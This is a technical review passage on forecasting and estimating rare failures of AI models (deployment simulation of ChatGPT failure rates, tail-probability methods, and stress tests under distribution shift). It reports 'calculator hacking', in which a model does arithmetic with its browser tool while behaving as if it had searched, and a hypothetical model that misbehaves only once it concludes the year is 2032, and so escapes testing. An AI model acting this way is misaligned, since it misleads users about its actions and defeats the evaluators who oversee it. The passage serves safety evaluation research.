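Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change since GPT-5.2.

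The formal test also found no overall gain over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The forecast for fabricated facts more than accounts for this difference, so the result depends a good deal on one category. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the realised rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that large changes matter most, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer still has to decide whether to believe a predicted jump.

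The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's old rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

The method did better at detecting that calculator hacking existed. This failure first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before that release. The researchers knew of no other new kind of misconduct in the period, so there is only one case by which to judge the method's ability to detect new failures.

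For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new types of failure. Assuming that the audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times, and allowing for up to ten unknown types, the researchers could rule out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000. If the audit could recognise every instance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 230,000 for any one type. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and estimating those requires extrapolation.

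In all these comparisons, the same grader judged both the simulated and the real replies, so a consistent bias would affect both rates and the forecast would still look accurate. The grader's false alarm rate must have been below 1 in 1,000 in most categories, because it flagged fewer replies than that in total. But for self-harm it flagged only 3.7 per 100,000 real replies, so even a false alarm rate of 2 per 100,000 would mean that more than half of those flags were wrong.

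### The simulator and the conversations

A forecast of a model's failure rate can be wrong because the simulator differs from the real service or because users' conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after GPT-5.4's release. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rate in the replay with the real one. The model and conversations matched those in real use, so any gap had to come from the simulator. They then compared that replay with one in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays used the same simulator, so any difference between them had to come from the conversations.

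The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If the simulator halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be correct despite both errors.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from that used to serve users, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulator but can't control what people will ask.

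Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search or a command may give different results on different days, and an unreleased agent could do damage on live systems. For a separate test on coding agents, the researchers used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first it wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI adds that failure rates in simulated and real GPT-5.4 sessions just about agreed within their margins of error.

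The conversations varied over time. In the median category, a single model's failure rate varied more from week to week than failure rates differed between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' behaviour may not explain all of this variation. Whatever the cause, a model's failure rate depends partly on when someone measures it. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

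Another advantage of real conversations is that they give the model few signs that it is being tested. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the items in conventional test suites.

### What outsiders can do with public chats

Only the developer has the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested what an outsider could do by repeating the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This is a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with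 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average forecast error for the misconduct categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. An outside tester could therefore distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but could not reliably detect that a failure had become twice as common in a new model. WildChat's conversations came from earlier ChatGPT users, and the researchers checked it only against ChatGPT, so it may be a poorer guide to other companies' models. It also contains only chats, so forecasting agents' failures this way would require a public collection of agent sessions.

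## Estimating failures too rare to sample

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so a failure that occurs in one reply in ten million would happen about 250 times a day. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30 million replies without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than one in ten million. Such a rate is also far too low for OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure. A tail probability is the probability of a failure so rare that ordinary sampling seldom shows it. Researchers estimate tail probabilities in four main ways, each of which requires something that ordinary sampling does not, such as an assumed curve or access to the weights.

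A failure can be rare because few queries provoke it, or because it appears in only a few of the model's replies to the same query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, with each word drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%.

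### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time, but p measures how likely the query was to produce a failure. A tester can therefore track how the highest elicitation probabilities rise as more queries are tested, even if no reply has failed yet.

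These probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues convert each one into a score:

Q = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of 0.0005 has a score of about −2.0, and a p of 0.05 has a score of about −1.1. They then borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard curves. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. If Q is now the score that one query in n exceeds, the logarithm of that share lies on a straight line:

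log(1/n) = aQ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose that the fit gives a = −5 and b = −17. Since log(1/n) is −log n, the line gives Q = (log n − 17)/5. For 1,000 queries, log n is 6.9 and Q is −2.02, so the worst query should have a p of about 0.0005. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.5 and Q is −1.10, which makes p about 0.05. (The paper's own formula for Q appears to have a sign slip. With these values it would give a p of 0.99 for 1,000 queries.)

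Ten points do not determine the slope a very precisely. If the line passed through the same score at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.09 with a slope of −4 and 0.03 with a slope of −6.

A deployment can be unsafe even if its worst query is unlikely to produce a bad reply. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the line to forecast this combined risk.

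They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. To save computation, they took p to be the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from its word probabilities. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

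The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a geometric average factor of about 3,000 or more. A developer who sees one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tends to overestimate, which is the more cautious error.

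A single harmful sentence poorly represents all the ways a model could give the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but this experiment covered less extreme probabilities, because a few hundred replies are too few to measure very small ones. They also forecast how often a developer's instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, would lead the model to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Those errors were also small, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does as an agent.

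None of these forecasts reached beyond a thousand times the size of the test, and all assumed that later queries came from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who change their approach after each refusal break that assumption.

### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

Importance sampling estimates the probability for a single query by making the failure common and then correcting for having done so. Angell and colleagues change the internal workings of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often. They sample replies from the copy, have a grader judge them, and give each harmful reply a weight:

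weight = probability of this reply from the original / probability of this reply from the copy

Both probabilities are easy to calculate, because each is the product of the probabilities of the reply's successive words. Dividing the sum of the weights by the number of samples gives the estimate for the original.

Suppose the original fails in 1 reply in 10,000, and the copy makes every failing reply 2,000 times as likely. The copy then fails in 20% of its replies. A sample of 500 replies from the copy will contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimated failure rate is about (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had drawn the 500 samples from the original instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

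Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They took their reference values from 10,000 direct samples per query and excluded queries that produced no failures in those samples, so the comparison supports the method down to about 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as 1 in 200 billion, which is too low to check with 10,000 samples.

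The method goes wrong when the copy fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The copy makes one kind 4,000 times as likely but the other only a tenth as likely. In 500 samples, the tester will probably see about 100 failures of the first kind and none of the second, and will get an estimate of 1 in 20,000, half the true total. About one run in 400 will include a failure of the second kind. That reply has a weight of 10, which pushes the estimate up to 2%, or 200 times the true value. The estimates average out to the true value over many runs, but almost all of them are too low.

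Long replies make this worse, because the weight is a product over all the words. If the original gives each word of a 200-word reply a probability 5% higher than the copy does, the reply's weight is about 17,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that stable weights do not prove that an estimate is good, because the sample may be missing an important kind of failure. They alter the copy in a different way, which is meant to spread the increase over all kinds of failure. For simple test events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to make the copy. These tests used small models and events whose true probabilities the researchers could establish independently, which is not possible for harmful behaviour in a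 large agent.

Importance sampling also does not correct the grader's errors. It estimates the share of the original model's replies that the grader would flag, so false alarms can still far outnumber real failures.

An estimate for one query may not hold for another, even if the two differ only in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. A tester therefore needs estimates for many wordings, and can then extrapolate from them as Jones and colleagues do. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were good, but the split was random, so most requests probably had rewordings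 in both parts. Predicting the worst case among new requests would be harder.

Only someone with the model's weights can make the altered copy, which rules out most outside testers of commercial models.

### Raising the threshold in stages

Subset simulation, which engineers introduced in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities, needs no access to the network's weights. It splits one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a fairly long reply, and one in ten of those prompts produces a very long one, then one prompt in a hundred produces a very long reply.

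*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to replies that run on for thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and waste computing power. Its method, RareTrap, first needs a precise definition of a random prompt. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model, called the surrogate. Changing the numbers slightly usually produces a similar prompt.

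For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its medium reasoning setting, with a threshold of 6,000 tokens, the procedure went as follows:

1. The researchers sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those replies and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the reply below 492 tokens. This took 900 more runs. The longest tenth of the replies in the new set had at least 1,022 tokens.
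3. They repeated the step with 1,022 as the minimum, and the longest tenth then had at least 2,243 tokens.
4. They repeated it with 2,243 as the minimum. Of the prompts in this last set, 23.3% led to replies of at least 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is the product of the four shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

The estimated rate is 2.33 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs. On average, 3,700 independent random prompts would produce fewer than one such reply, and there is a 42% chance that they would produce none.

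The procedure needs a scale of severity on which to rank prompts. Reply length is one such scale, but "the agent deleted the database" is either true or false, so a tester would have to invent a measure of how close the agent came. Even with a scale, the prompts that cause the worst failures may not resemble those that cause moderately bad ones. If some prompts cause endless replies but all similar prompts cause short ones, the search will probably miss the endless replies and the estimate will be too low. The prompts in later stages are also variations on a few kept from earlier stages, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 independent prompts.

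Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They do not claim that RareTrap is accurate for much rarer events. They also warn that ties, such as many replies of the same length, can bias the shares.

The estimated probability applies only to the model together with the chosen distribution of prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B's replies reached 20,000 tokens in 54.5% of cases when the prompts were built from its own vocabulary, and in 0.93% when they were built from that of a small Qwen model. Across the experiments, changing the surrogate changed the result by a factor of up to about 100. Neither percentage is the rate that users would experience, since nobody writes prompts by drawing random numbers. In the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts,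 so the result also depends on the filter.

The method allows comparisons between models when the same surrogate is used for all of them. On the same distribution of prompts, 0.4% of the replies from Qwen3-14B reached 20,000 tokens, while every reply sampled from Phi-4-reasoning did. The method is therefore a standard procedure that gives a number, like a tension test for steel, but it has no equation that uses that number to predict the result on a different set of prompts.

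Liu and colleagues use a similar idea within the replies to a single prompt. They start many replies at once and pause them at intervals. Suppose there are 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and 5 look as if they might turn harmful. The program copies these 5 until there are 50, and thins the other 95 down to 50. Each suspicious reply now has a weight of 0.001 and each of the others 0.019, so the two groups' total weights are still 0.05 and 0.95. All the replies then continue separately. If two of the suspicious replies and none of the others end in failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.002.

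Every word comes from the original model, not from an altered copy whose failures might differ. Liu and colleagues use the network's internal activity to judge which partial replies look suspicious, so their method again requires access to the weights. They prove that a bad judgement makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. A tester who later changes the definition of failure can reuse the same replies, whereas an altered copy made for the old definition may produce too few failures of the new kind.

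### Reading the probability off the weights

Importance sampling and subset simulation both have to produce some failures before they can estimate how often failures occur. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, describes a case where this might be impossible. A model behaves well unless it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles to 2032, but a capable model might notice other details that do not fit and behave as usual. The failure would then have a tiny probability in every test but be very likely once 2032 came.

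Estimating the probability of an output can be easier than finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give an extreme example from cryptography. The function SHA-256 turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Nobody has a practical way to find a text that gives a particular string, but the outputs look random, so the probability that a random text gives that string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

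The Center hopes to do something similar with networks. Suppose the weights show that a model fails only if three internal checks succeed together, and that each succeeds for 1 input in 1,000. The tester can then estimate the probability of failure without finding a failing input. It is 1 in a billion if the checks are independent, but 1 in 1,000 if they always succeed together. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the assumption about how the checks are related.

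Wu and Hilton tried an early version on language models with one to four layers, estimating how often a particular token became the model's top choice after a string of random tokens. They used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. Methods that fitted a distribution to the network's internal values or outputs and extrapolated it did better than ordinary sampling, though one only barely. Importance sampling did better still.

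That ranking depends partly on the scoring. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives only 1.4. An estimate of zero, which importance sampling often gave for the rarest events, would receive an infinite penalty. The researchers avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which a tester in practice would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the penalty with one that stays finite at zero and can weigh underestimates and overestimates differently. Their own method, a relative of subset simulation that works on the network's internal values, often did best when both errors were penalised about equally. A method that tends to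 overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Someone deciding whether to release a model that could do great harm might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, even though it is less accurate.

The Center has since found a method that beats sampling without running the network, but only for networks with random weights. In a simple case, a single unit receives a number drawn from the standard normal distribution and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling would take about 3,400 samples to reach a standard error of 0.01.

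*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks of such units. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.) The method starts with inputs that follow a bell curve and calculates the averages of the first layer's outputs and how these outputs vary together. More elaborate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Each version uses the numbers from one layer to calculate those for the next, until it reaches the output.

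Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required precision, its method takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, the number of units per layer. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the paper acknowledges that its unoptimised programs often took longer to run than sampling.

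The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a value in the last layer would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. The typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, when that many samples would almost always include no value above 3. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly as low as 1 in 57 million.

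The method relies on random weights because a sum of many unrelated contributions tends to follow a bell curve, so a few corrections to that curve are enough to describe the sum. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so a trained network might respond strongly to one particular combination of many inputs. That response could depend on the higher-order terms that the calculation leaves out. The calculation also starts from a formula for the distribution of the inputs, and there is no such formula for photographs or for what users write.

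Wu and colleagues think an estimator for trained networks would need information from the training process to identify which of those terms matter. The Center compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The next step would be to update the estimate after each small change that training makes, which the Center expects to be much harder.

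## Stress tests with changed inputs, new settings and damaged hardware

The failure rates in the last two sections each apply to one source of inputs. But a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier will use it on images from its own machines and patients, and a driving system will eventually be used in fog. In a stress test, the tester deliberately changes the inputs, the setting or the hardware and measures how much worse the network performs. These tests have produced the closest thing yet to the steel engineer's equation, a straight line that relates a network's accuracy in one setting to its accuracy in another, although how well it fits ranges from very closely to hardly at all, depending on the change.

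### Choosing the stresses and grading them

A tester chooses stresses based on the operating domain and the list of possible failures. For a camera, these might be blur, noise and bad weather. For a language model, they might be typing errors and rephrased questions. Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply image changes like these to a standard set of labelled photographs, usually at five levels of severity. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) used such scales on five networks. For driving scenes, brightness level 1 adds 20 to each pixel's value and level 5 adds 100. For text, the level is the number of edits, so a question at level 3 has three typing errors or three words replaced by synonyms.

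Like the scores in a failure mode and effects analysis, these levels give only a ranking, so level 4 blur may be much harder than level 4 noise. An average over all levels is good enough for comparing two networks on the same benchmark, but it doesn't predict accuracy on a foggy road.

The tester also has to make sure that the original answer is still right after the change. Arif and colleagues tried to automate this check with a score for how much altered images differ from the originals. But some combinations of changes had equal scores even though one left the image recognisable and another did not, so a person still has to look at the images.

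Other stress tests use data from a different place or time. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, includes satellite photographs from later years and tissue samples from other hospitals. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), training methods that excel on artificial changes still show large performance gaps on WILDS. Testing a model on artificial changes, such as blurred photographs, therefore can't replace testing it on data from a new hospital.

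### Tests without an answer key

Labelling new data is expensive. Metamorphic testing avoids it by checking a relation that should hold between a model's outputs for two related inputs. If the tester brightens an X-ray slightly, the diagnosis should stay the same. If a language model classifies "Oslo is north of Rome" as true, it should also classify "Rome is south of Oslo" as true. Sometimes the output should change. If the tester mirrors a photograph of a road, the steering angle should switch from left to right.

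Suppose a tester brightens 1,000 unlabelled X-rays and the network changes its label, normal or abnormal, on 60 of them. For each of those 60, one of the two labels must be wrong, so the network made at least 60 errors in 2,000 outputs, or 3%. The test gives no upper limit on the number of errors, because it doesn't detect a fracture that the network misses in both versions.

The relation itself can also be wrong. For example, mirroring a road puts the oncoming traffic on the other side, so a different manoeuvre may be correct.

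A related method compares several networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, searched for such disagreements and found thousands of errors. One steering network correctly turned left when shown a photograph but turned right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version. This method misses any error that all the networks share.

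### Predicting the effect of combined changes

A lane-detection network may handle fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Three kinds of change, each at levels 0 to 5, give 216 combinations, and a fourth kind brings the total to 1,296.

Software testers have long used combinatorial interaction testing to reduce this number. They assume that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most failures, so they choose tests that include every pair of levels at least once. With three kinds of change, 36 tests can cover every pair. These tests will expose many failures that a particular pair causes, but they don't measure accuracy on the other 180 combinations.

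TestifAI, the method of Arif and colleagues, runs the 91 tests that involve at most two changes and predicts the results of the 125 that involve three. It does this by fitting a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, to the 91 results, so it can take account of how changes interact. A simpler method is to multiply the accuracies measured after each change, which assumes that the effects are independent. If a network is right on 90% of images after a change in contrast, 80% after a change in scale and 70% after blurring, the predicted accuracy after all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. But multiplying counts the network's errors on unaltered images once for each change, so it works only if there are almost none. If a network is right on 82% of unaltered images and two changes have no effect, the product is 67%, although the true figure is still 82%.

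Arif and colleagues then ran all 216 combinations to check the predictions, and they report an aggregate error of less than 7%. In the harshest region, which matters most to a safety tester, all three changes were at level 3 or above, and the error reached 10.9 percentage points for one network. More than 90% of the predictions for individual combinations were within 10 points, but this figure includes the combinations the forest had learned from. If all the larger errors were among the new combinations, up to about one in six of those predictions was off by more than 10 points.

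The method needed roughly 60–80% fewer runs of the network. Most of the reduction came from skipping the 125 tests, and the rest from ending a test once successive batches of 100 images gave nearly the same accuracy. With four kinds of change, 171 tests were enough to predict the other 1,125 about as well. If a failure appears only when three changes coincide, tests that combine fewer changes don't reveal it, so Arif and colleagues suggest running a few of the larger tests where a tester suspects such a failure. A forest's predictions apply only to the network and changes tested, so adding snow, for example, requires new tests.

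### Neuron coverage

Programmers measure how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. A bug in a line that no test executes stays hidden. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input often executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the units, or neurons. They instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

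The analogy with code coverage is weak, because a unit can be active whether the network's answer is right or wrong. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one unit for noses and another for the colour red. It might mistake a clown for a car when both units are active. A photograph of an ordinary face activates the first unit and a photograph of a red car activates the second, so the two together give full coverage of both units without testing an image, such as the clown, that activates both at once.

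Some experiments find a link between coverage and failures. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that, in every network studied, tests that covered more of the pathways identified as critical failed more often. This doesn't establish the same link for ordinary neuron coverage, which counts every unit equally instead of first selecting the pathways that matter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found that searches guided by coverage exposed fewer defects than searches guided by the network's gradients. However, retraining with the gradient method did not repair the defects found by the coverage searches, so the two may expose different weaknesses.

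Most of the other evidence is negative. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with a larger share of adversarial (error-provoking) images tended to have lower coverage on one of the more elaborate measures, with a correlation of −0.54.

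In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared language-model inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage. But coverage rose with the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups by one measure and 30 by another. Coverage is therefore a reasonable check that a test set isn't repetitive, but weak evidence that the tests would find faults.

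Some newer measures lack the basic properties of coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one, which uses the variance of each unit's output. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has run more tests. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

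### Accuracy on the line

The strongest regularity in this field links a model's accuracy on data like its training data to its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured both for more than 3,000 trained models. For many shifts, the two figures lay almost exactly on a straight line after a probit transformation.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.64 for 95%. The relation is

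probit(shifted accuracy) = a × probit(original accuracy) + b

ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs that researchers collected by closely following the procedure for the standard ImageNet test. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a as 0.946 and b as −0.309 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the right-hand side is 0.842 × 0.946 − 0.309, or about 0.487, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 69% on ImageNetV2. A network with 90% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 82% on ImageNetV2.

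Across the 219 models that Miller and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in transformed accuracy. It explained 99.0% for small photographs with artificial fog and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. In the cases they examined, changing a network's size, the length of its training or the amount of training data only moved it along the line.

This resembles the fatigue equation for steel, whose constants also have to be measured. With Baek and colleagues' constants for CIFAR-10, another standard test, a network with 80% accuracy should get about 68% in fog and 64% in snow. To find a and b, a tester needs labelled images from the new conditions and a collection of models. The tester can then use the line to predict how another model will do in those conditions, but not how any model will do in conditions for which nobody has data.

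Baek and colleagues predicted accuracy on new data without labelling it. They took pairs of networks and counted how often both gave the same answer, right or wrong. Where accuracy on the new data followed a line when plotted against accuracy on the original data, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274 on a probit scale. It predicts 71% accuracy for a network that scored 80% on the original data, while the accuracy line predicts 69%. Their full method had an average error of at most 2% where the line held. Accuracy was scattered whenever agreement was, so a tester can check whether to trust the prediction before labelling anything.

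Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which assumes that the inputs of two classes form two bell-shaped clouds and that each model separates them with a flat boundary. The probit of a model's accuracy is then the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. If the shift reduces that distance by 30% for every model and leaves the spread unchanged, every probit falls by 30%, and a model with 95% accuracy drops to about 87.5%. But b is zero in this theory, which does not fit ImageNetV2. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that two joined straight segments, without the probit, fit ImageNet models almost equally well, so the excellent fit of the probit line may be partly luck.

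### Equal on the test, unequal in use

The linear relationship between models' accuracy on original data and on changed data can break down when the only change is random noise. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary noise to small photographs, a line explained only 44% of the variation in the models' accuracy on the noisy photographs. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the photographs, it explained 93%. This fits their theory, which treats each class of images as a cloud of points. Ordinary noise widens the clouds proportionally more in some directions than in others, so models that rely on different features lose different amounts of accuracy.

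Models that were 95% accurate on slides of breast cancer tissue from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging differed. This is known as underspecification. The training data and the standard test do not determine which of several rules a network learns, and the rules give different answers only in new conditions. Random starting weights did not fully explain the variation, because differences between types of model remained when the researchers averaged each type over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the slides reduced the variation but did not remove it.

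Many later results concern spurious correlations, such as the one between snow and bears that one network used to identify bears. A network that relies on snow does better on the original test and worse on bears in a forest. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that in datasets with such correlations, the relation between accuracy on the original test and accuracy on shifted data stays curved even after a probit transform. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data also fail when these correlations are strong. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks that show a line do so because their shifts leave the harmful correlations largely intact. If so, published benchmarks make the line look more dependable than it would be in use.

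### Moving to another hospital

In medical research, external validation means testing a model on patients from a place that took no part in its development. The best-known case involves a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was made by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software. The tool is a simpler statistical model than a deep network, but with either kind of model, a hospital needs to know whether it works on its own patients.

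In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured the probability that the tool gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the tool raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

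*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a validation can also look good while hiding a problem. The researchers trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Networks that did better on the original data also did better on the new X-rays, with a correlation of 0.86. But the researchers then found a subset of 55,000 new X-rays, about 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. For example, the networks that were better overall did worse on patients with diseases of the lining of the lungs.

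A network can be more accurate overall but less accurate for most patients. Suppose that three-quarters of the films belong to one group, and that network A is right on 60% of that group and 50% of the rest, while network B is right on 58% and 80%. Overall, A is right on 57.5% of the films and B on 63.5%. A hospital going by overall accuracy would choose B, although it is worse for three-quarters of the patients.

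Salaudeen and colleagues searched for X-rays that would show this pattern, and such a search could produce it by chance. To guard against that, they chose the X-rays with one group of networks and measured the correlation with another. The positive correlation remained in random selections of X-rays. By the researchers' usual threshold, the hidden group ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to 75% of these X-rays. A hospital should therefore ask for results by type of patient and disease as well as the overall figure.

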